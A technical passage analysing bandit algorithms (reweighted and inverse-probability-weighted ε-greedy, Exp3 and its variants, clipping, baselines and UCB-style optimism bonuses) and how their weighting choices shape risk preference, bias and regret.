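Results for related versions of plain ε-greedy have the same form. *Statistical Inference for Online Decision-Making* (2020) bounds the regret of a version in which payoffs also depend on observed circumstances by a multiple of the sum of the $\varepsilon_t$. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) considers a family of ε-greedy algorithms whose regret is of order $\log T$ at the lowest level of exploration and of order $T^\alpha$ at higher levels. Theorem 2 puts the exponent above one half. For comparison, Slivkins shows that an algorithm that drops an arm once the data clearly indicate it is worse has regret of order $\log T$ for any fixed gap, and at most of order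 $\sqrt{T\log T}$ for two arms when the gap can be arbitrarily small.

The comparison with $1/t$ is a little unfair to reweighting, though, because logarithmic regret for ε-greedy requires a schedule with the right constant. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give the schedule as $\varepsilon_t=K/(d^2t)$, where $K$ is the number of arms and $d$ is a positive number below the smallest gap, and warn that performance degrades quickly if $d$ is not close to that gap. For two arms with payoffs between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.1, the constant is at least 200. A schedule of $200/t$, capped at 1, makes about 980 random choices in 10,000 rounds, more than four times as many as $t^{-0.49}$. The $t^{-0.49}$ schedule makes more random choices in total only after about 660,000 rounds.

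Extra exploration also shortens the delay in finding a better variable arm. Suppose the fixed arm pays 0 and the variable arm has expected payoff $\mu$. The weighted total drifts by $\mu\sqrt\pi$ per round on average, which is at least $|\mu|\sqrt{\varepsilon_t/2}$ in the direction of $\mu$. Under the theorem's schedule, the accumulated drift is of order $t^{3/4+\kappa/2}$. Random fluctuations are only of order $\sqrt t$, so the total eventually has the same sign as $\mu$ and the algorithm settles on the better arm.

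For negative $\mu$, this is Proposition 2, which states that Reweighted ε-greedy chooses inferior arms with vanishing probability if the best arm is fixed and centred. The drift argument is shorter than the published proof sketch and also covers positive $\mu$. In the earlier example of a variable arm drawn from $U[-1,1.2]$, the argument implies that the better arm leads in roughly 80% of runs or more by round 1,000, whereas plain ε-greedy with $\varepsilon_t=1/t$ was still choosing the fixed arm more than half the time. The calculation doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the exploration.

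### A third arm

Haupt and Narayanan call the restriction to two arms crucial. They support this with a simulation that uses $\varepsilon_t=t^{-0.49}$ and has three arms: the fixed arm, the $U[-1,1]$ arm, and an added arm whose payoff is always −1. With the third arm added, the algorithm favored the fixed arm over the variable one. They don't explain why this happens.

The variance argument doesn't supply one either, since it predicts that the two good arms each end up with about half of the choices. Once the algorithm has tried the new arm, that arm's score stays negative, so it can never overtake a fixed arm that scores 0. Which of the other two arms the algorithm favors still depends on the sign of the variable arm's weighted total. That total still has variance $\sigma^2$ per round, because the weights use the actual choice probabilities, and the central limit theorem still applies.

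A small short-run effect works in the same direction as the simulation result. With three arms, each neglected arm gets only a third of the exploratory choices instead of half, so its payoffs carry weights about 22% larger, and their total takes longer to become approximately normally distributed. This effect seems too weak to produce a clear preference for the fixed arm. Some of that preference could come from sampling noise over 100 runs, or from a detail of the program that the paper doesn't describe. The simulation should be rerun with more rounds and more runs before anyone relies on it.

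The restriction to two arms matters when a third arm is tied with the others. Suppose a fixed arm pays 0 and two variable arms have identical centred distributions. The algorithm never pulls both variable arms in the same round, so their weighted totals are uncorrelated and, in the limit, independent. The fixed arm leads only when both totals are negative, which happens a quarter of the time, whereas a risk-neutral algorithm would choose it a third of the time. With five such variable arms, the fixed arm would lead in about 3% of rounds, compared with 17% under risk neutrality. This derivation from the algorithm's definition is not in the paper, and it implies a preference for variable arms, the opposite of the preference in the simulation.

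### The zero point of the payoffs

Adding a constant to every payoff can change the choices of Reweighted ε-greedy, although it does not change those of plain ε-greedy. The weights multiply payoffs, and multiplying by 10 leaves an average of 0 unchanged but raises an average of 1 to 10. The two-arm derivation below follows from the formula for the score. Haupt and Narayanan do not discuss this problem, but they limit Theorem 2 to centred arms.

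With ε constant at 0.02, the leading arm has choice probability 0.99 and the neglected one 0.01. If both arms have expected payoff 1, their recorded payoffs after reweighting average about 1 for the leader and 10 for the neglected arm. A few exploratory pulls can then lift the neglected arm's score above the leader's. Once it leads, its score falls as payoffs of about 1 accumulate, and the other arm begins to catch up. In the long run, each arm leads half the time and both score about 1.1.

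This switching is harmless when the arms are tied, and it produces the equal split required for risk neutrality. But it gives an inferior arm far too many pulls. If the expected payoffs are 1 and 0.9, the scores balance only when the worse arm leads in 35% of rounds, at which point both score about 1.05. The algorithm then loses about 0.035 per round, while plain ε-greedy with the same ε would lose 0.001 in the long run. Subtracting 0.9 from every payoff, so that the expected payoffs are 0.1 and 0, removes most of the excess pulls.

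If ε shrinks over time, the worse arm's share of pulls goes to zero, but slowly. With $\varepsilon_t=t^{-0.49}$ and the same two arms, the worse arm still has over a third of the pulls at round 10,000, and the accumulated loss is about 360. Forced exploration accounts for only 10.7 of that loss.

Negative payoffs have the reverse effect. If both arms have expected payoff −1, the leader's payoffs are counted as about −1 and the neglected arm's as about −10. Each exploratory pull makes the neglected arm look worse, so whichever arm gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. This does no harm when the arms are tied. But if the expected payoffs are −1 and −0.5 and bad luck puts the better arm behind, its payoffs are counted as about −5, so the algorithm keeps choosing the worse arm and loses about 0.5 per round. At ε = 0.02, the better arm can recover only if its expected payoff is about ten times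 closer to zero than the leader's. As ε approaches zero, the multiplier grows without limit, and even an arm with that advantage can no longer recover.

Changing only the reward coding, from 1 for success and 0 for failure to 0 and −1, turns an algorithm that keeps switching arms into one that can get stuck on the wrong arm.

The published evidence is consistent with this derivation but hardly tests it. Proposition 2 covers only a best arm whose payoff is always 0, and the 2026 draft omits this result. The other evidence on regret comes from two simulations. The first compares an exponential arm with a noisier arm of higher mean, and the second has arms with means of 0.35, 0.5 and 1. In both, the algorithm chose the best arm most of the time, but all the expected payoffs are positive, so lock-in could not show up. The one uncentred simulation of risk neutrality compares $U[0.25,0.75]$ with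 $U[0,1]$, both with mean 0.5. Haupt and Narayanan take the equal split between these arms as a sign that Theorem 2 holds more widely. The switching may instead have caused the equal split, and rerunning the simulation with both arms shifted down by 1 would be a quick test.

*Policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the choice probabilities directly in response to each payoff, have a similar sensitivity. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a version that subtracts a constant, the baseline, from the payoff and divides the result by the choice probability. In a two-arm problem with fixed payoffs of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of their runs converged on the worse arm, depending on the step size. Any baseline strictly between 0 and 1 guarantees convergence on the better arm. In their method, payoffs that are positive after subtracting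 the baseline cause the lock-in, which is the opposite sign from the one derived above. Such a payoff raises the probability of the arm that produced it, so frequent choices reinforce themselves. Reweighted ε-greedy instead averages the payoffs and gives smaller weights to those from the frequently chosen arm.

The zero point also matters on real data, though perhaps for other reasons. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, compared two codings of the same outcomes on more than 500 classification datasets. In terms of payoffs, the first coding gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second gives 0 and −1. Their ε-greedy algorithm did significantly better with the first coding on 99 datasets and significantly worse on 27, as the derivation would suggest. But a purely greedy algorithm, in which every choice has probability 1 and the weights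 drop out, also did better with the first coding, by 136 datasets to 42. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the coding affects the variance of the estimates and how good the learner's starting guess is, and neither explanation involves square-root weights.

Survey statisticians have a standard remedy for the underlying defect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that a common estimate built from probability weights changes when one adds a constant to every outcome, and that dividing by the sum of the weights cures this. For Reweighted ε-greedy the equivalent step is to replace the number of pulls in the denominator:

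$$\tilde\mu_a(t)=\frac{\sum_{s\le t,\;a_s=a} r_s/\sqrt{\pi_a(s)}}{\sum_{s\le t,\;a_s=a} 1/\sqrt{\pi_a(s)}} .$$

This is a true weighted average, so an arm with a constant payoff of $c$ has a score of $c$, and adding a constant to every payoff raises all scores equally. The proof of Theorem 2 still works. When the fixed arm's payoff is 0, the variable arm has the higher score if its numerator is positive, and that numerator is the same weighted total as before. Because shifting the payoffs no longer matters, the result extends to a fixed and a variable arm with the same expected payoff, whatever its value. Haupt and Narayanan did not try this version. It would still need as much exploration, and it would still choose the fixed arm only a quarter of the time when two identical variable arms are tied with it.

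## Dividing payoffs by the full choice probability

Square-root weighting evens out the variance of an arm's total but leaves the estimate biased. Dividing each payoff by the full choice probability π removes the bias. This is *inverse-probability weighting*, which survey statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If a survey reaches a household with probability 1/50, that household's answer stands for 50 households. Similarly, a payoff from an arm that the algorithm had a 5% chance of choosing counts 20 times.

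### An unbiased total

Let $\mathbf 1\{a_s=a\}$ be 1 if the algorithm chose arm $a$ in round $s$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_s=a\}\,r_s}{\pi_a(s)}\;\Big|\;\text{history}\right]=\pi_a(s)\cdot\frac{\mu_a}{\pi_a(s)}=\mu_a ,$$

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{s=1}^{t}\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_s=a\}\,r_s}{\pi_a(s)}\right]=t\,\mu_a .$$

The first line holds because the history fixes $\pi_a(s)$ before the payoff arrives, and the second follows by summing over rounds. Dividing the total by $t$ therefore gives an unbiased estimate of $\mu_a$, however the algorithm reacts to lucky or unlucky payoffs.

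Haupt and Narayanan test a version that divides the weighted total by the number of pulls $N_a(t)$ instead of $t$. They call it unbiased, but the proof works only with $t$. The difference is harmless when the other arm always pays 0, because the choice then depends only on the sign of the total. It matters when expected payoffs are not zero. Suppose two arms always pay 1, and after 1,000 rounds the algorithm has chosen one 950 times and the other 50 times. Both weighted totals are around 1,000. Dividing by $t$ gives both arms a score of about 1, while dividing by $N_a(t)$ gives the first about 1.05 and the second about 20.

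### A preference for the variable arm

Haupt and Narayanan ran ε-greedy with this statistic on a fixed payoff of 0 and a variable payoff drawn from $U[-1,1]$. The algorithm chose the variable arm most of the time, so the correction had turned risk aversion into risk seeking. They explain that dividing by $\sqrt\pi$ was exactly enough for neutrality, so dividing by π, which is smaller, overcorrects.

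The oscillating-walk formula, with $\alpha=1$, gives the size of the effect. With ε = 0.1, the variable arm's total moves in 95% of rounds while it is positive, by 1.05 times the payoff. While it is negative it moves in only 5% of rounds, but by 20 times the payoff. The variance per round is $\sigma^2/\pi$, which is $1.05\sigma^2$ above zero and $20\sigma^2$ below, so

$$\theta_1=\frac{\sqrt{20}}{\sqrt{1.05}+\sqrt{20}}\approx 0.81 .$$

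The variable arm leads about 81% of the time, compared with 19% without weights. With exploration included, the algorithm chooses it in 78% of rounds.

With $\varepsilon_t=1/t$, the effect should be stronger still. An exploratory pull at round 1,000 has weight 2,000, so a payoff of 0.5 adds 1,000 to the total. The algorithm then plays the variable arm almost every round, at a weight near 1, and the total typically takes several million rounds to return to zero. An exploratory payoff of −0.5 subtracts 1,000, but this can be reversed much sooner. The next exploratory pull has about an even chance of coming before round 4,000, and by then a single payoff can change the total by several thousand.

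This doesn't contradict the proof, because an unbiased estimate can be positive most of the time. With ε = 0.1 and payoffs of standard deviation 1, the unbiased estimate after 10,000 rounds averages about +0.008 in the 81% of runs where it is positive and about −0.036 in the other 19%, and these averages cancel exactly when weighted by frequency. But ε-greedy ignores how far ahead an arm is, so its choices depend on how often the estimate is positive.

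### Exp3

Inverse-probability weighting became standard in bandit algorithms for a reason unrelated to risk. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) drops the assumption that each arm has a fixed payoff distribution and lets an adversary assign each arm any sequence of payoffs between 0 and 1. The paper's example is choosing a route for data packets, where costs can shift in ways no one can model. Regret in this setting is the shortfall against the single arm with the highest total payoff in hindsight.

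Their algorithm, Exp3, gives each of the $K$ arms a weight $w_a$, starting at 1, and has one parameter γ between 0 and 1. Each round has four steps.

1. Compute the choice probabilities $\pi_a=(1-\gamma)\,\dfrac{w_a}{\sum_b w_b}+\dfrac{\gamma}{K}$.
2. Draw an arm at random with these probabilities and observe its payoff $r$.
3. Record $\hat r=r/\pi$ for the chosen arm and 0 for all the others.
4. Multiply the chosen arm's weight by $\exp(\gamma\hat r/K)$.

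With two arms and γ = 0.1, both arms start with probability 0.5. If the chosen arm pays 1, Exp3 records 1/0.5 = 2, multiplies the arm's weight by $e^{0.1}\approx1.105$ and raises its probability to about 52%. The same payoff from an arm at the lowest possible probability, 0.05, is recorded as 1/0.05 = 20 and multiplies the weight by $e\approx2.72$. No single round can multiply a weight by more than this, because the term $\gamma/K$ keeps recorded payoffs at or below $K/\gamma$.

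For any payoff sequence, Auer and colleagues prove that

$$G_{\max}-\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{Exp3}}]\;\le\;(e-1)\,\gamma\,G_{\max}+\frac{K\ln K}{\gamma},$$

where $G_{\max}$ is the best arm's total payoff and $G_{\text{Exp3}}$ is the algorithm's. The first term grows with γ and includes the cost of exploring, while the second shrinks as γ lets the algorithm learn faster. The best compromise over $T$ rounds gives a regret of at most $2.63\sqrt{TK\ln K}$. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, γ is about 0.009 and the bound is about 310, or 0.031 per round. Auer and colleagues also show that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of $\sqrt{KT}$, so Exp3 is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

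Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's later version, which drops the term $\gamma/K$ and works with losses, tightens the constant, giving a regret bound of $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) describes versions whose expected computing time per round does not grow with the number of arms. According to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), seeing only the chosen arm's payoff increases the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt K$.

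Exp3 uses the same weights that made ε-greedy prefer the variable arm, but it is much closer to neutral. If one arm always pays 0.5 and the other pays 0 or 1 on a coin flip, a rough calculation puts the average probability of choosing the coin flip within one percentage point of one half at the horizon for which γ was tuned. In a single run, that probability typically strays to about 37% or 63%. Exp3 stays near neutral on average because it responds gradually to the size of a lead, and leads are still small at that point. If the algorithm runs far beyond its horizon with the same γ, even ordinary leads become decisive. Exp3 then behaves like ε-greedy with ε = γ, and the coin flip leads about 58% of the time.

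### When one payoff counts as a hundred

The algorithm records a payoff of 1 from an arm with π = 0.01 as 100, and it records 0 for that arm in the other 99% of rounds. The average is 1, as it should be, but the standard deviation is about 10. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) gives this spread as the reason it is hard to guarantee low regret for Exp3 with high probability.

The expected regret nevertheless stays small, and a recent lemma helps to explain why. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026) considers exponential weights with learning rate η, the multiplier in the exponent, when no recorded payoff exceeds $1/\eta$. It bounds their regret by

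$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\eta\sum_t \mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi(t)}\big(\hat r_a(t)\big),$$

where the variance measures how much the recorded payoffs differ across arms within one round. With inverse-probability weights, that variance works out as $r^2(1-\pi)/\pi$, where $r$ and π belong to the chosen arm. It is 99 for a payoff of 1 at π = 0.01, but only 0.01 for a payoff of 1 at π = 0.99. Averaged over the arm that the algorithm might draw, it is at most $K-1$. The huge entries are rare enough for the average regret to stay under control.

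A single run does not have this protection. *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (Pogodin and Lattimore, 2019) proves that the variance of the regret over $n$ rounds can grow as $n^2$, the worst possible rate when losses are bounded. The result covers both INF, whose expected regret is of the best possible order, and Exp3 without forced exploration.

The proof uses two arms and losses instead of payoffs. In the first half, arm 1 loses a constant amount α of at most 1/2 per round and arm 2 loses nothing. In the second half, arm 1 loses nothing and arm 2 loses 1 per round, so arm 1 is better overall. During the first half, the algorithm shifts to arm 2, so whenever it draws arm 1, it divides the loss by a small π. For a suitable α, there is a fixed chance, however long the horizon, that arm 1's recorded loss exceeds $n$ by the halfway point, although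 its true loss is at most $n/4$. The algorithm may then never try arm 1 again, in which case it loses at least $n/4$ more than if it had always played that arm.

The expected regret can still be small because regret can be negative. In other runs the algorithm switches to arm 1 soon enough to do better than either arm alone, and those gains offset the disastrous runs in the average. Pogodin and Lattimore suspect that few people appreciate how severe the problem is. Their theorem does not cover algorithms that use the log barrier, a different way of turning totals into probabilities, and they speculate that these algorithms are more stable.

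The failure is another hot stove effect, but here the weights also enlarge the bad record before the algorithm stops collecting data.

### Floors and added bonuses

The term $\gamma/K$ in Exp3 is a floor on the choice probability. Auer and colleagues included it so that the algorithm would not miss an arm that starts badly and improves later. It also limits the variance of the payoff estimates without biasing them. The drawback is that the algorithm has to keep drawing arms even after they have proved poor.

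With two arms and a million rounds, the minimum choice probability in the tuned algorithm is about 0.00045. If an arm pays 1 in every round but is always chosen with that probability, its weighted total has a standard deviation of about 47,000. This is far less than the arm's actual total of a million, but well above the expected-regret bound of a few thousand.

Auer and colleagues built a second algorithm, Exp3.P, whose guarantee holds with high probability. In every round it adds $\beta/\pi_a$ to each arm's estimate, whether or not it chose that arm. For ten arms and a million rounds, the usual setting is β ≈ 0.0005, which adds 0.0005 per round to an arm at π = 0.95 and 0.05 to one at π = 0.01. This deliberately makes the estimates too high, especially for rarely chosen arms, so bad luck is less likely to make the algorithm neglect a good arm. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial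 Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) uses Exp3.P for this reason and describes the added term as a bias that controls the variance of the regret.

Exp3.P also keeps the floor. *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) points out that such algorithms typically have to make at least on the order of $\sqrt{KT}$ random draws, or about 3,200 for ten arms and a million rounds. When many arms are poor, these draws alone make the regret grow steadily, and the algorithms tend to do badly even on very simple problems.

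### Implicit exploration

Neu's own algorithm, Exp3-IX, has no floor. It works with losses between 0 and 1 and records

$$\tilde\ell=\frac{\ell}{\pi+\gamma}$$

for the chosen arm. Kocák, Neu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations*, had introduced this estimate for problems in which one choice also reveals the losses of some other arms. With γ = 0.01, a loss of 1 at π = 0.01 goes down as 50 instead of 100, and no recorded loss can exceed $1/\gamma=100$.

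The expected recorded loss is $\ell\,\pi/(\pi+\gamma)$. With γ = 0.01, this is 99% of the true loss for an arm at π = 0.95 but only half for one at π = 0.01. Rarely chosen arms therefore look better than they are, and the algorithm returns to them more often, which is why the method is called *implicit exploration*. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) calls it "merely pretending to explore" and compares it with a floor on the choice probabilities, which reduces variance by distorting the sampling rather than the estimates.

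Neu proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every arm satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\tilde\ell_t-\ell_t\big)\le\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2\gamma}.$$

The argument relies on the inequality $\tilde\ell\le\frac{1}{2\gamma}\ln(1+2\gamma\hat\ell)$, where $\hat\ell=\ell/\pi$ is the unbiased estimate. The logarithm limits large estimates enough that the expected value of $e^{2\gamma\tilde\ell}$ is at most $e^{2\gamma\ell}$. The exponential of $2\gamma$ times the accumulated excess of $\tilde\ell$ over $\ell$ therefore never rises in expectation, so it is unlikely ever to become large.

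The bound rules out the disaster in Pogodin and Lattimore's example. For two arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, Neu's recommended γ is about 0.0004. With 95% probability, the algorithm then overstates no arm's total loss by more than about 4,400. In Pogodin and Lattimore's example, the algorithm has to overstate arm 1's loss by more than a million. The corresponding bound on the regret,

$$2\sqrt{2KT\ln K}+\left(\sqrt{\frac{2KT}{\ln K}}+1\right)\ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

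is about 12,200, while Exp3 without exploration risks losing 250,000.

Neu also compared the algorithms in a simulation with ten arms and a million rounds. Eight arms had a mean loss of 0.5 and a ninth had 0.4. The tenth had 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second. Over 50 runs per setting and a wide range of learning rates, Exp3-IX did much better than Exp3.P and handled the change far more reliably than plain Exp3. It still drew every arm roughly $\sqrt T$ times, although its design doesn't require this, so it is unclear how much exploration an algorithm can avoid.

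### Clipping

A blunter remedy is to cap the weight, for example at 20. A payoff of 1 at π = 0.01 then counts as 20 instead of 100, and the arm's recorded payoffs average a fifth of the true value. Neu mentions a smoother version that records $\ln(1+2\gamma\hat\ell)/(2\gamma)$ and allows the same guarantees. With γ = 0.01, it turns 100 into about 55.

Clipping and implicit exploration pull the estimates of neglected arms towards zero. This bias is optimistic when the arms are scored by losses, because zero is the best possible loss. With positive payoffs, zero is the worst value, so neglected arms look poor and the algorithm regains the pessimism that the weights were meant to correct.

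Shrinking the largest weights also changes the risk preference of ε-greedy. The figures below use the oscillating-walk formula with ε = 0.1, a fixed payoff of 0 and a centred variable arm.

| Weight on each payoff of the variable arm | When it leads (π = 0.95) | When it trails (π = 0.05) | Share of time it leads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 19% |
| $1/\sqrt\pi$ | 1.03 | 4.47 | 50% |
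| $1/\pi$, capped at 10 | 1.05 | 10 | 69% |
| $1/(\pi+0.05)$ | 1 | 10 | 70% |
| $1/\pi$ | 1.05 | 20 | 81% |

A cap of about 4.6 would make the algorithm risk-neutral, and a lower cap would make it risk-averse again. An engineer who sets the cap only to limit variance is therefore also choosing a risk preference, probably without knowing it.

### Self-normalised weights and baselines

Dividing an arm's weighted total by the sum of its weights, as in the remedy for square-root weights, gives the *self-normalised* estimate. This estimate stays within the range of the arm's observed payoffs, even after a single lucky pull at π = 0.01.

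Self-normalising brings back some of the original bias. Suppose an arm pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the algorithm pulls it in round 1 with π = 0.5. In round 2 it pulls the arm again with probability 0.95 after a +1 and 0.05 after a −1. After two rounds, the expected value is −0.225 for the plain average of the arm's payoffs, −0.14 for the self-normalised estimate and 0 for the unbiased estimate. The self-normalised estimate is still biased because the algorithm usually doesn't pull the arm again after a −1, and dividing by the sum of the weights cancels the weight of a single observation. This bias shrinks as data accumulate.

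A *baseline* reduces variance without adding bias. The algorithm picks a number $b$ before the round, records $b$ for every arm, and adds $(r-b)/\pi$ for the arm it chooses. The expected record is still $\mu_a$, because the added part averages $\mu_a-b$. If an arm's payoff is always 1, a baseline of 0.9 lowers the variance at $\pi = 0.01$ from 99 to about 1. The best baseline for an arm is its own expected payoff, which the algorithm is trying to learn. Past data can supply a guess without causing bias, as long as the guess doesn't use the current payoff. *Doubly robust* estimates use a prediction for each situation as the baseline.

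A baseline removes only the variance that comes from the level of the payoffs. The arm's own noise still adds $\sigma^2/\pi$ per round.

Neither remedy makes ε-greedy risk-neutral. Self-normalising doesn't change the sign of any score, so at ε = 0.1 the variable arm still leads 81% of the time when the other arm has a fixed payoff of 0.

A good baseline can even strengthen the preference for the variable arm. In the example with a fixed payoff of 0.5 and a coin flip, with totals divided by $t$ and no baseline, the fixed arm's total is random too, because the weight on each payoff depends on when the algorithm drew it. The variance of the difference between the two totals is 5.5 per round when the coin flip leads and 10.3 when it trails, so the coin flip leads about 58% of the time. A baseline of 0.5 turns the fixed payoff into 0 and removes its noise. This makes the estimates more precise,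 but the coin flip then leads 81% of the time.

### Positive and known choice probabilities

The proof of unbiasedness divides by the choice probability π, so it needs π to be positive for every arm in every round. If an arm has zero probability in half of the rounds, no weight can make up for the payoffs missing from those rounds, and the expected total is half of what it should be.

Deterministic rules fail this requirement most severely. A rule that always picks the arm with the highest score gives that arm π = 1 and all others π = 0. Every observed payoff then has a weight of 1, so the weighted total equals the unweighted total. Dividing it by the number of pulls gives the ordinary sample mean with its usual bias, and dividing it by $t$ confounds the arm's mean payoff with how often the algorithm chose it.

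Neu notes that deterministic rules also fail against an adversary. With two arms, an adversary who knows the rule can, in each round, give a payoff of 0 to the arm the rule will choose and 1 to the other. The algorithm then earns nothing, while one of the arms pays 1 in at least half of the rounds.

Adding a little randomness restores the guarantee, but dividing by a small π produces large weights. If a rule with two arms explores uniformly at random in 1% of rounds, the arm it chooses only when exploring has π = 0.005, so its payoffs get a weight of 200.

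The algorithm must also record the value of π at the moment of choice, along with the payoff. This is easy for ε-greedy and Exp3, which compute their probabilities before drawing an arm. An error in the recorded value biases the estimate. If the true probability was 0.02 but 0.01 was recorded, every payoff from that arm counts double, and collecting more data does not correct the error.

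## Adding an upper-confidence bonus

An *optimism bonus* requires only a count of how often the algorithm has chosen each arm, whereas the two kinds of weighting require a record of choice probabilities. The algorithm adds the bonus to each arm's sample mean, and the bonus shrinks as that arm is chosen more often.

The standard rule of this kind, *UCB1*, always picks the arm with the highest *index*

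$$\hat\mu_a(t)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{N_a(t)}} ,$$

where log is the natural logarithm. The index is an upper confidence bound, a value that the arm's true expected payoff is unlikely to exceed. Haupt and Narayanan combine the idea with random exploration. Their *Optimistic ε-greedy* picks an arm at random with probability $\varepsilon_t$ and otherwise picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a(t)+\rho\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a(t)}} .$$

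An untried arm has an infinite index, so the algorithm soon tries every arm. UCB1 is the case $\rho=\sqrt2\approx1.41$ without random exploration. Here and in everything below, ρ is outside the square root, as in Haupt and Narayanan's notation. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2021) puts ρ inside the root, so its value is the square of the one used here. In that notation, UCB1 has ρ = 2, and Haupt and Narayanan's ρ = 2 becomes ρ = 4.

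Adding a constant to every payoff raises all the indices equally and changes no choices, so the position of the zero point doesn't matter here, though it was a problem for Reweighted ε-greedy. The scale of the payoffs matters instead, because multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on choices as dividing ρ by ten.

### How a neglected arm comes back

Suppose one arm always pays 0.5 and the other pays 0 or 1 on a coin flip. After 20 rounds of UCB1, each arm has had ten pulls, and the coin-flip arm has paid 1 only twice, so its sample mean is 0.2. Both arms have a bonus of 0.77, so the fixed arm has the higher upper confidence bound, 1.27 to 0.97.

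UCB1 now plays the fixed arm, whose bonus shrinks with every pull. The coin flip's bonus grows slightly because $\log t$ grows. After 35 rounds, the fixed arm has had 25 pulls and its index is 1.03, while the coin flip's index is 1.04. UCB1 therefore tries the coin flip again in round 36. If that flip fails too, the sample mean drops to 0.18, but UCB1 still tries the coin flip again in round 42.

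After the same bad start, by contrast, plain ε-greedy with $\varepsilon_t=1/t$ would on average take until about round 3.3 million to make six exploratory pulls of the coin flip, and all six would have to succeed to bring its sample mean back to 0.5.

Haupt and Narayanan describe the bonus as a drift towards the origin, which plain ε-greedy lacks. The longer the algorithm goes without choosing an arm, the more strongly the bonus favours trying it again, however low its past rewards.

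The sample mean of $N$ payoffs with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt N$, and the bonus is $\rho\sqrt{\log t}/\sqrt N$. The bonus therefore equals $\rho\sqrt{\log t}/\sigma$ standard errors, whatever $N$ is. For UCB1 and a coin flip, this is 8.6 standard errors at round 10,000, far more than bad luck is likely to produce.

### Why the shares even out

Kalvit and Zeevi prove that for two tied arms with payoffs between 0 and 1, each arm's share of the pulls tends to one half if ρ is greater than 1, even when the arms have different payoff distributions.

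Suppose the first arm already has a share $\lambda>1/2$ of the pulls and the algorithm picks it again. Then its sample mean must exceed the other's by at least

$$\rho\sqrt{\log t}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_2}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_1}}\right),$$

because the other arm has the larger bonus. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages of bounded payoffs stray, limits the probability of such a difference for given pull counts to

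$$t^{-2\rho^2\left(1-2\sqrt{\lambda(1-\lambda)}\right)} .$$

For UCB1 at round 10,000 and $\lambda=0.9$, the bound is about 4 in ten million. At $\lambda=0.6$ it is 0.48, which is useless. This stage therefore shows only that neither arm's share can fall towards zero.

The second stage uses the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes the largest fluctuations of a sample average over an unlimited run. Since both arms now have a fixed minimum share of the pulls, their sample means differ by at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt{\log\log t/t}$. A lasting imbalance in the pulls would create a difference in bonuses of order $\sqrt{\log t/t}$, which eventually exceeds the difference in means, so no imbalance can last.

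"Eventually" can mean a very long time, because the ratio of the two quantities falls only from 0.49 at round 10,000 to 0.35 at round one trillion. Kalvit and Zeevi suspect that this slowness led earlier researchers to wrongly conclude that the shares have no fixed limit.

A more direct estimate is possible when one arm is fixed. UCB1 keeps the two indices nearly equal, since it always raises the count of whichever arm is ahead. If the variable arm's sample mean is off by $Z$ standard errors, setting the indices equal gives

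$$\frac{N_{\text{variable}}}{N_{\text{fixed}}}\approx\left(1+\frac{\sigma Z}{\rho\sqrt{\log t}}\right)^2 .$$

For the coin flip at round 10,000, bad luck of one standard error leaves the variable arm with 44% of the pulls, and equally good luck gives it 55%. Even at round one trillion, the range is 47% to 53%. But with the bonus, good and bad luck have effects of similar size, whereas in plain ε-greedy the effects of bad luck lasted much longer than those of good luck.

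Haupt and Narayanan build on this work in their Theorem 3, which states that there is some $\rho_0>1$ such that Optimistic ε-greedy is risk-neutral for any $\rho\ge\rho_0$ and any exploration schedule that tends to zero. Unlike the theorem on square-root weighting, it sets no minimum for exploration and no limit on the number of arms.

The proof is a sketch that skips the step from Kalvit and Zeevi's result, which concerns each arm's share of all past pulls, to risk neutrality, which concerns the probability of choosing an arm in a given round. A rule that strictly alternated between two arms would give them equal shares, yet its probability of choosing each arm would alternate between 0 and 1. Equal shares do imply that the choice probability, averaged over rounds, tends to one half, which is enough for most purposes.

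In another respect, the result on shares is stronger, because under UCB1 nearly every run is balanced, whereas risk neutrality allows lopsided runs as long as they cancel out on average. Kalvit and Zeevi give the example of platforms that assign tasks to workers, where equally good workers expect similar amounts of work in the run they are actually in.

### Experiments with two arms

Kalvit and Zeevi also simulated the example above, a constant 0.5 against a coin flip, with 20,000 runs of 10,000 pulls each. Under UCB1, the error in the coin flip's sample mean, measured in standard errors, was close to normally distributed, as it would be if the number of pulls had been fixed in advance. If the algorithm had often abandoned the coin flip after bad luck, the distribution would have been lopsided. UCB1's sample means do still have a slight downward bias. In a companion experiment with two identical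 arms paying 0 or 1, each arm's share of the pulls clustered around one half.

*Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* (Khamaru and Zhang, 2024) compares a bonus rule with ε-greedy at ε = 0.1. Both arms had an expected payoff of 0.3 and normal noise with standard deviation 1. Over 5,000 runs, the errors in the second arm's sample mean were close to normal with the bonus but clearly not normal under ε-greedy.

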